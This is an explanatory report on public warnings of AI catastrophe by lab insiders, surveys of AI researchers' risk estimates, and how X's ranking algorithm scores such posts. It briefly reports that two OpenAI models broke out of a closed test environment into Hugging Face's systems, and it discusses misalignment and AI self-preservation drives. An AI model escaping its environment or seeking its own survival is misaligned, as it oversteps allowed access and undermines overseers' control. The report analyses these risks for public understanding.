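# Warnings of AI Catastrophe on Social Media: What AI Workers Believe, How Their Claims Spread and How the Public Responds

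## What the warnings say and who has made them

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) warn publicly that it could kill everyone, that people could use it to do enormous harm, or that it will take many of the world's jobs. Such warnings predate ChatGPT. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalled. The warnings became frequent in 2023. By 2026 employees were posting them on X (formerly Twitter), where a resignation notice by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views that September. Most of the companies involved are American, as is most of the evidence about how such claims spread and who believes them. That evidence runs to December 2026.

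In this report, a frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. An insider is a current or former employee of such a lab who speaks about its work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Newspapers often use a looser definition. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), for example, requires only reasoning and problem-solving abilities that exceed those of humans.

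Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. If machines permanently held all the power, that would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies, and it is the subject of most polls.

P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People apply the term to quite different events, so their figures are not directly comparable. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has given a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, according to Fast Company Middle East. The same article reports that Jan Leike, a safety researcher, put his p(doom) between 10% and 90%, a range too wide to be very informative. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure of 25%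 in September 2025, the catastrophic consequences he had in mind included severe job disruptions and dangerous misuse as well as a loss of human control, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### The argument behind most of the warnings

Most of the warnings rest on an argument about a race. Labs already have their models write much of their code, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its own share at more than 80% in June 2026. Labs also expect models to do more of the design and training of their successors, possibly faster than humans could, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. But a model's goals or behaviour may diverge from what its developers intended, which is called misalignment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that misalignment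 may not show until the model has more autonomy or ability. Nobody has a dependable way to prevent it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only methods that can "nudge" AIs (Fortune, 2026). A lab that stopped to solve the problem would risk falling behind less cautious rivals, so each one keeps going. People who make this argument conclude that if the race continues, somebody will build a superintelligence before anybody knows how to control it, and humanity may not survive.

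Some of these steps have better support than others. The companies attest to the race and to the share of code. Misbehaviour is also documented. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The step from there to extinction is a forecast. Self-improvement would have to be fast, and misalignment would have to persist in far more capable systems without anyone stopping them in time. Insiders differ in how much of this they assert. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reprints a statement in which Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. In the same collection, a Google DeepMind employee who signs as Xerxes makes a more modest point, which readers can accept even if they reject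 Gao's. Xerxes says testers can check whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet check whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

### Three claims that run together

Online, people often mix the claim that AI could kill everyone with claims about misuse and job losses. The claims differ in who, if anyone, asked the AI to do what it does. In most extinction warnings, the AI does something nobody asked for. In warnings about misuse, it does what a criminal, a terrorist or a government asks, and in warnings about jobs, it replaces workers by doing what a paying customer asks, well and cheaply.

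So a remedy for one danger can leave the others alone, or make them worse. Suppose researchers found a way tomorrow to make every AI perfectly obedient. The fear of losing control would mostly go away, but a would-be poisoner would have a more reliable assistant and employers would have one reason fewer to keep human staff. Evidence does not carry over easily either, since a model that escapes from a test environment tells us little about the prospects of accountants. (Misuse and extinction do meet at the far end: someone might, in principle, use AI to design a disease that kills everyone.)

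Insiders sometimes warn about the misuse of AI without claiming that machines will slip out of human control. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees signed a letter urging the two companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI. The letter followed Anthropic's refusal to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

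More often, the people who draft warnings combine the claims themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best-known open letter on the subject, asks in four questions whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization. They do this because more people can find their own worries on a longer list.

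News coverage blurs the claims further. CNN (2026) counted "massive economic upheaval" among the existential risks that Hinton talks about. In the same week, the Axios newsletter *AI+* (2026) combined in a single item two safety-minded resignations, a viral essay about jobs by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, an Anthropic report that touched on chemical weapons, and one sentence by an OpenAI engineer, Hieu Pham: "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." According to *What Will Be Left For Humans To Do?* (2026), on the small blog Growthyweb, which quoted more of the post, Pham went on to ask what would be left for humans to do once AI becomes too good at everything. That suggests he was writing about purpose and work, though alongside the other items in *AI+* his sentence reads like a fear of extinction.

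### From open letters to personal posts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, dated its letter 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories within days, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. None of these three worked at OpenAI. The number of signatories later reached 31,810, but no frontier lab paused.

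On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* published an interview in which Hinton explained that he had left Google, after a decade there, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had signed neither of the open letters then in circulation, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies while he still had the job. Much of what he said concerned misuse, and he told the paper it was hard to see how to "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He also feared that future systems could threaten humanity. He wanted scientists to work together on controlling the technology before anyone scaled it up further, but he made no formal demand.

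Four weeks later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, together with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The statement names no specific measure, which is presumably why rivals could agree on it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that, according to the preamble, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short joint statement might make it easier.

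Jan Leike did without a common text. He led the alignment work at OpenAI until May 2024, and his first announcement on X, which thezvi's *OpenAI: Exodus* reproduces, read in full "I resigned." A longer thread followed on 17 May. In it he wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line that Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, put in their headline. He asked for one thing, and he asked his old employer for it: OpenAI had to become a "safety-first" company. The post drew 6.1 million views by the count in Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. (A view is one display of a post on a screen, so one person can account for several.)

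Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic, posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X on 9 February 2026, his last day. He made no demands. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from many connected crises, of which AI and bioweapons were only two. He also described pressures within the company "to set aside what matters most", without specifying them, and said he hoped to explore a degree in poetry. Lichtenberg reports that the letter drew roughly a million views in 48 hours. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, a note from later that week, Sharma says he had not expected it to travel so far and had only wanted to say goodbye honestly.

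That same week, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in a *New York Times* essay about advertising in ChatGPT, and two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI announced their departures on X. Reporters wrote of a "wave". Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, examined each case and found that they had little in common. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge told him the wave was partly an illusion, because AI had become a bigger story and so each exit made news. Shevlin also thought real disputes inside the companies might be adding to the number of exits.

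Joint letters continued alongside personal posts. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely, and strong public support. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, employees of the labs published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Leike, who was by then at Anthropic; and Coxon, who signed six weeks before his own post.

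The request in the July letter is narrower than the one in 2023. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world slow automated AI development if it ever needs to. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and the letter does not use the word "extinction". Mowshowitz wanted blunter language but thought the restraint wise, since people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be lethal, objected to the restraint. He argued that the public can take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack companies, while many signatories are thinking of human extinction.

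People who give interviews have a different constraint, because a reporter writes the story. In 2023 Hinton worried that readers of the *Times* article would think he had left Google in order to criticise it. He denied this on Twitter, then conceded "Maybe I over-reacted", as Truth or Fiction recorded. People who post have neither constraint. They need only an account, and they choose the words and the timing. Nobody has to find the story worth printing, or collect and confirm names, as the Center for AI Safety did by email and personal contact. Even the July letter lists one OpenAI employee by his X handle, "roon". He says he signed with his real name and the organisers decided that the handle was "cooler".

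No editor asked Sharma which crises he meant, and Manthorpe observed that many readers took the letter to mean that the existential risk from AI was growing. No one checked how his job would sound to outsiders either, and Anthropic later had to tell CNN that he was not the company's head of safety. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called it "not uncommon" for such letters to be advertisements for the person leaving, since enough loaded hints will usually produce a few headlines. That seems a poor fit for a man planning to study poetry, as Landymore more or less admits, but someone who reads only the post cannot easily tell whether it is self-promotion.

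Confidentiality agreements can limit what AI workers post. In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven of them from OpenAI and six of them anonymous, published an open letter about this problem, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws focus on illegal activity and much of what worried them was legal. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with boards, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who go public when other channels have failed. Twenty months later, Sharma wrote in a footnote to his letter that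 he would like to share two internal documents describing his concerns in more detail, but that his confidentiality agreements did not allow it.

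## What people who build AI believe about the risk

Confidentiality agreements keep some insiders quiet, and others have nothing alarming to report or don't want to post. The people who warn in public may therefore differ from the others who build AI. Jacob Coxon still made a claim about all of them when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that those who develop the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*.

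Someone who says AI "could" cause a catastrophe may put the chance at one in a thousand or one in two. To learn how common and how strong the fear is, researchers have to ask many people the same question, including those who would never post about it. Several teams have done this with AI researchers in general, but there is much less evidence about staff at the frontier labs.

### Two surveys that seem to disagree

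The most quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. About 15% of those contacted, 2,778 researchers, took part.

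*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its main question. The first asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the third asked how likely it was within the next 100 years. The median answer (the middle one when all are put in order) was 5% for the first and third versions and 10% for the second. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

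Those medians are inconsistent as forecasts, because losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause human extinction and so cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. No respondent contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version of the question. Part of the gap may also come from rounding, because people who are unsure tend to answer 5 or 10 and seldom 7. Still, AI Impacts concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent across different wordings. It also mentions an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who first gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of the chance of extinction fell nearly a millionfold. AI Impacts doubts that this result would hold in other settings.

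The critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had a different complaint. They suspected that the results leaned towards alarm, since some of the project's money came from funders close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI. Grace's best answer was to look only at people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so activists cannot have produced the figure. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same number as everybody else, 5% may mostly mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

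In April 2026 an article by Elizabeth Gibney in the journal *Nature*, on whether doom warnings are realistic, gave a much more reassuring figure of 3%. The figure comes from a University College London (UCL) survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI preprints to take part. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty topics and put 3.4% of them, about 126, under existential risk.

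The 3% is the share of researchers who named this risk when they could name only one worry. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, and 7.1% named unemployment. These figures don't show how many researchers worry about each risk, because those who named one may also worry about others.

The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) as separate topics, though a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition. Together with existential risk, these topics come to 12% at most, and probably less, because one answer could count under as many as three topics. Karanam, the student who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the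 full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment. She and her colleagues still regard the result as a corrective to media hype.

The two teams criticise each other's surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides how unsure they are. AI Impacts replies that the UCL team had a lower response rate, 4% compared with its own 15%. The UCL paper gives 7.6%. Both figures for the UCL survey are correct, because 7.6% of the people invited started it and the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed were 4.3% of those invited. The AI Impacts response rate is higher than either figure, but most of the people it contacted did not respond.

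The two results are compatible, and ten imaginary researchers are enough to show how. Suppose they answer both questions like this:

| Researcher | Chance of extinction or similar | Biggest worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | Hype |
| B | 0% | Bias |
| C | 1% | Misinformation |
| D | 2% | Jobs |
| E | 5% | Criminal use |
| F | 5% | Privacy |
| G | 15% | Misinformation |
| H | 20% | Power of a few companies |
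| I | 35% | Criminal use |
| J | 80% | Extinction |

The median lies between E and F, at 5%. The mean is 16.3%, since the ten estimates add up to 163. Four of the ten researchers put the chance above 10%, and one names extinction as the biggest worry. A journalist describing these same ten people could honestly report that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of catastrophe, that the average estimate is 16%, that 40% of researchers see a risk greater than one in ten, or that only one researcher in ten worries most about extinction.

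The example resembles real survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the version of the AI Impacts question that 1,321 people answered. The mean needs careful interpretation because a few very worried people can raise it considerably. Removing J from the table lowers the example's mean to about 9% without changing its median.

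Researcher I puts the chance of catastrophe at 35% but worries more about criminals. These answers are compatible, because people do not rank their worries by multiplying the probability of an event by the number of deaths. Criminals are already using AI, while extinction may be decades away, if it happens at all. People can also take a risk seriously without naming it as their main worry, just as most drivers wear a seat belt though few would say that dying is what worries them most about their car.

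### Newer and broader surveys

Both sets of answers are old for this field. When *Nature* printed the 3%, the answers behind it were nearly two years old, and they predate the agents that broke out of test environments in 2026. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That suggests opinion has moved, or at least that unease is no longer a minority view. It does not provide a new probability, since people can want a slowdown because they worry about jobs, cyberattacks or the pace of development.

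*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) reports the results of a Delphi exercise with 272 experts, in which participants give estimates, see a summary of the others' answers, and then revise their own. They judged that, if things go on as they are, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic harm" within five years. The study's examples of such harm are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A purely financial disaster could therefore qualify, and humanity would survive harm on either of those scales.

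Other surveys ask how researchers feel about AI in general rather than about extinction, which helps in understanding people who fear AI but still build it. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise two. In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public and found the experts more optimistic about AI, though both groups wanted more regulation. Bao, Calice and Brossard surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, about 8% of those they approached, and grouped them by how much risk and benefit they saw. The largest group, 41%, saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. In the UCL survey itself, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

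A researcher can therefore be enthusiastic about AI and also think it might kill everyone. People who hear only about that fear will think AI researchers are more pessimistic than the surveys show.

### Do people worry because they know more?

AI researchers disagree about the risk far more than specialists usually disagree about their own subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested researchers' knowledge to find out why. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 usable responses (about 10%). Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers, most of whom he had recruited through an AI safety fellowship.

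Of these experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve concern and still be exaggerated. Field saw two camps in the answers. One regards AI as a tool that we can switch off if it goes wrong, and the other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

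He then asked how well they knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that an intelligent agent will tend to seek things like survival and resources because they help with almost any goal. 21% knew the idea fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard the name. Those who knew it were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The same pattern appeared with scalable oversight, or methods for supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% believed we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

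Field's data do not show that sceptics are sceptical because they have not met the arguments, though he leans towards that view. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risk is overstated is 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The ten or so safety researchers could account for much of that correlation, because they know the term from their work and many people take such jobs because they are already worried.

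Field also tested whether reading the arguments would make people more worried. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including a passage by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and one from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth was an ordinary *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the *Wired* article did. This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers are calm merely because they haven't seen the arguments. The reading took under five minutes, and only 87 people reached the questions after it, or about twenty per text.

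Larger numbers point the same way. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates that were similar to other people's, or somewhat higher. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between prior exposure and estimates among 89 people who came to hear Soares at Harvard, at least before the talk began, although people who choose to attend a lecture on extinction are hardly a cross-section of anything. (Newcomers in that audience did raise their estimates afterwards, which is some evidence for the first reading, and an hour with a persuasive speaker is a stronger dose than a page of text.)

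A third possibility is that both the reading and the worry follow from an earlier belief about where AI is going. In the UCL survey, 5% of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1% of those who did not. Someone who expects machines to match people at everything has reason to worry and to read about instrumental convergence, while someone who thinks it will never happen has little reason to do either. On this evidence, ignorance would be a poor guess at why sceptics doubt the risk.

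### What staff at the labs have put their names to

Surveys of researchers reach few people at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and do not report their answers separately. Karanam notes that the share of researchers naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities, but "industry" there includes any company that employs someone who writes AI papers. People usually cite signatures and posts instead as evidence of what staff at the frontier labs believe.

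The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The letter doesn't give the number of people who could have signed, so we can't tell how common the signatories' view is. They would be about a quarter of those eligible if that group were 5,000 researchers, but under 3% if it were 50,000 employees of every kind.

The letter's signatories agreed that there is "a real risk" of AI development outrunning our ability to understand or control it, but they did not estimate the chance of extinction. Their comments on the letter's website give different reasons for signing. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. Dawn Song wrote about AI agents that find and exploit flaws in real software. Laura Weidinger objected to a "mindless race" without assurances on governance or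 the public interest. At Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, signing did not take much courage once a co-founder of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed. Still, the letter shows that worry about the pace of AI extends well beyond a few departing employees.

We have to rely on individuals for actual probabilities. The best known is Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, who replied to Coxon's thread that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. That is well above the 5% median in the 2023 survey, even though Hubinger was estimating only the chance of everyone dying within ten years. The researchers surveyed could count any permanent disempowerment, and two of the three versions of the question set no deadline. Hubinger says his colleagues share his belief that AI could kill everyone,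 but he gives the probability only as his own.

Others joined in, which also helped Coxon's thread spread. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects several of the posts. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know his probabilities for "literal extinction", but thought humanity would need to be lucky to avoid the various ways AI could go badly. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

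These people are well placed to know what their colleagues say over lunch, and I see no good reason to think they are inventing it. But they are a selected group, because people who agreed with Coxon had a reason to reply to him, while people who thought he was exaggerating could keep quiet. Several of them also work on safety, where worrying about risk is part of the job. Field's respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the safety researchers averaged 1.6 while people in industry averaged 3.6. If opinion within the labs is split in a similar way, what a safety team says over lunch is a poor guide to what other employees believe.

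These figures are also rough. A source in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders take the number more literally. The same article points out that if Boeing's head of safety gave one-in-ten odds that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, passengers would not treat it as a thought experiment. Their concern would be reasonable, because 10% is not a small risk even as a rough guess, and someone who says it to mean "I have no idea" has not ruled out 30%.

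A YouGov poll of 2,177 US adult citizens in February and March 2026 provides almost no evidence about what the people who train AI models believe. YouGov asked respondents whether they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Among those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults, a difference too small to mean anything. That group could include people who once sold phones or ran a help desk, and "a technology" could mean a nuclear weapon. The one visible difference is that tech workers were more likely to have an opinion. Among them, 51% said they were not concerned, compared with 45% of all adults, and fewer were undecided.

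### Why they stay

Coxon resigned, as people presumably would if they thought their employer had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone they know. Most of those who publicly agreed with him did not resign, and they gave little explanation in their posts.

Some think their work helps reduce the risk. Turner wrote that it was "literally my day job to think about how to stop that". Hubinger admitted in a post that there was no plan, but also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Safety staff seldom explain their reasoning in posts, which is that somebody is going to build these systems and it is better if people who worry about the risk are involved.

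The race between the labs is another reason to stay. If rivals press on regardless, one resignation changes little, and those who want a slowdown may do more by pushing for it from inside. Coxon seems to partly agree. He urged other researchers to think twice about their work, but suggested that they take the moment "to call for different conditions", which they can do as employees. Some may also stay because AI could bring enormous benefits. The July letter begins with the hope that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", and the 41% of AI scientists who see both great risk and great benefit probably share that hope.

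Critics bring up money first. Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios, and many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing, meant to make the company's product seem powerful by saying it might end the world. Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo's writers were not persuaded. They asked whether he would still do it once the listing brought in billions, why the staff had taken so long to speak, and whether it wasn't Hubinger's own job to produce a plan for alignment.

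The marketing theory does not fit the facts very well. Turner and Coxon had left their companies and said the same as those who stayed, and telling investors that the firm is not on track to control its product would be a strange way to attract investment. But the complaint was also about incentives. People can be sincere about a danger and still be paid a great deal to add to it, and a large stake in the company gives them a strong reason to find the arguments for staying persuasive. Thomas's offer also requires no sacrifice from him, because nobody can sell him that 1%.

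The harder objection is that employees who stay to reduce the risk may add more to it than they take away, by helping a lab move faster or look responsible. Someone who studies alignment can at least argue that their work reduces the risk overall. That argument is much harder to make for people who work on pretraining, the large first stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities. Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before he resigned.

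## How a ranking algorithm spreads a post

An insider who posts a warning on X can count on reaching only some followers. Most other people will see it only if users share it or X's ranking algorithm shows it to them. This algorithm chooses and orders the posts each user sees.

X has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You. X (2026) explained the program's stages in notes with its May release. A fuller release on 13 August contained the numbers X uses to rank posts, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), a report on a Russian security news site (Antipov, 2026).

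### From the post to a stranger's screen

Suppose a researcher with 800 followers leaves a lab and posts a warning on X. X builds a separate feed for each user who opens the app, and the warning appears in that feed only if the algorithm ranks it high enough against other posts.

The program starts by gathering a few thousand candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, which is how the warning becomes a candidate for the 800 followers. Another component, Phoenix, searches for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It turns the user's record of likes, replies and shares into a long list of numbers, turns every post into a similar list, and picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. The warning may well become a candidate for somebody who has spent the week replying to posts about AI, but probably not for somebody who only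 reads about football.

Next, the program removes old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that contain words or come from accounts the user has muted or blocked. Antipov gives the age limit as 48 hours, but JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the August code with the help of AI, says that different sources of posts have their own limits. A warning probably has about two days to spread through most of this feed.

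Phoenix then estimates the probability that the user will like each remaining post, reply to it, copy its link, report it and so on. The part of Phoenix that does this is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from the language model Grok-1. X's May notes list 15 such reactions, and JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code. The program combines the predictions into a single score for each post and then adjusts that score.

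Some of the adjustments matter a good deal to a researcher with 800 followers. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same to reposts and replies from accounts the user does follow. It also lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. To help small accounts find an audience, the August code can lift a post to about 15th or 16th place in a user's feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has been displayed fewer than 1,000 times.

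X then does a last check of the 50 highest-scoring posts for spam, violence and other problems. This check is stricter for posts by people the user doesn't follow. JOPR counted 26 rules that X skips when the user follows the author, so X can hide a warning from other users while the author's followers still see it. About 35 posts reach the screen, along with advertisements.

If the user replies to the warning or copies its link, that reaction becomes part of the record. Antipov, citing X's comments in the code, reports that a reaction mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave similarly. A post can therefore spread through the feed without anyone at X deciding it deserves a large audience. When people who follow AI news react to the warning, the program raises its estimate that others like them will react too and shows the post to more of them.

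### How a post gets its score

The formula in X's notes is short:

**score = Σ (weight × probability)**

The sum has one term for each reaction. X sets the weights, and Phoenix supplies the probabilities for each pair of user and post. In August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Unwelcome reactions had large negative weights, such as −43.2 for pressing "Not interested" and −234 for reporting the post.

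The example below uses those weights, but the posts and probabilities are invented. The calm post explains what a safety test can and cannot detect. In the alarming post, a former employee writes that the lab may kill everyone by 2030. The user follows neither author.

| Reaction | Weight | Calm post: probability | Calm post: points | Alarming post: probability | Alarming post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
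| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.3% | 0.015 | 1.2% | 0.060 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.002% | −0.005 |
| **Score** | | | **0.035** | | **0.095** |

The alarming post scores much higher because this user is more likely to reply to it and to send it to a friend, even though they are less likely to like it. The formula has no term for alarm, and a reply earns the same points whether it reads "this is terrifying" or "what nonsense".

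Suppose another user is tired of hearing about the end of the world, and their chance of pressing "Not interested" on the alarming post is 0.4% instead of 0.1%. If everything else stays the same, the post's score falls to −0.034 and the calm post ranks higher. Frightening posts can therefore fill one person's feed and be almost absent from another's.

As soon as X published the weights, many users wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight for a report is 468 times as large as the weight for a like (234 versus 0.5). X explained on 14 August that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not numbers of likes or reports, and that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. Without a very large weight, the risk of a report would hardly affect the score.

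### Limits of the published code

X changes these weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, written about the algorithm's first release in 2023, warned that platforms tend to adjust their weights frequently. In 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, according to a figure quoted in Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). By August 2026 a reply counted ten times as much as a like.

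The latest release came in early December 2026. The best available account of it is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with Claude's help. Mick reports new weights of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "Not interested". If the other weights stayed the same, the invented posts would now score 0.037 and 0.089, and the alarming one would still score higher.

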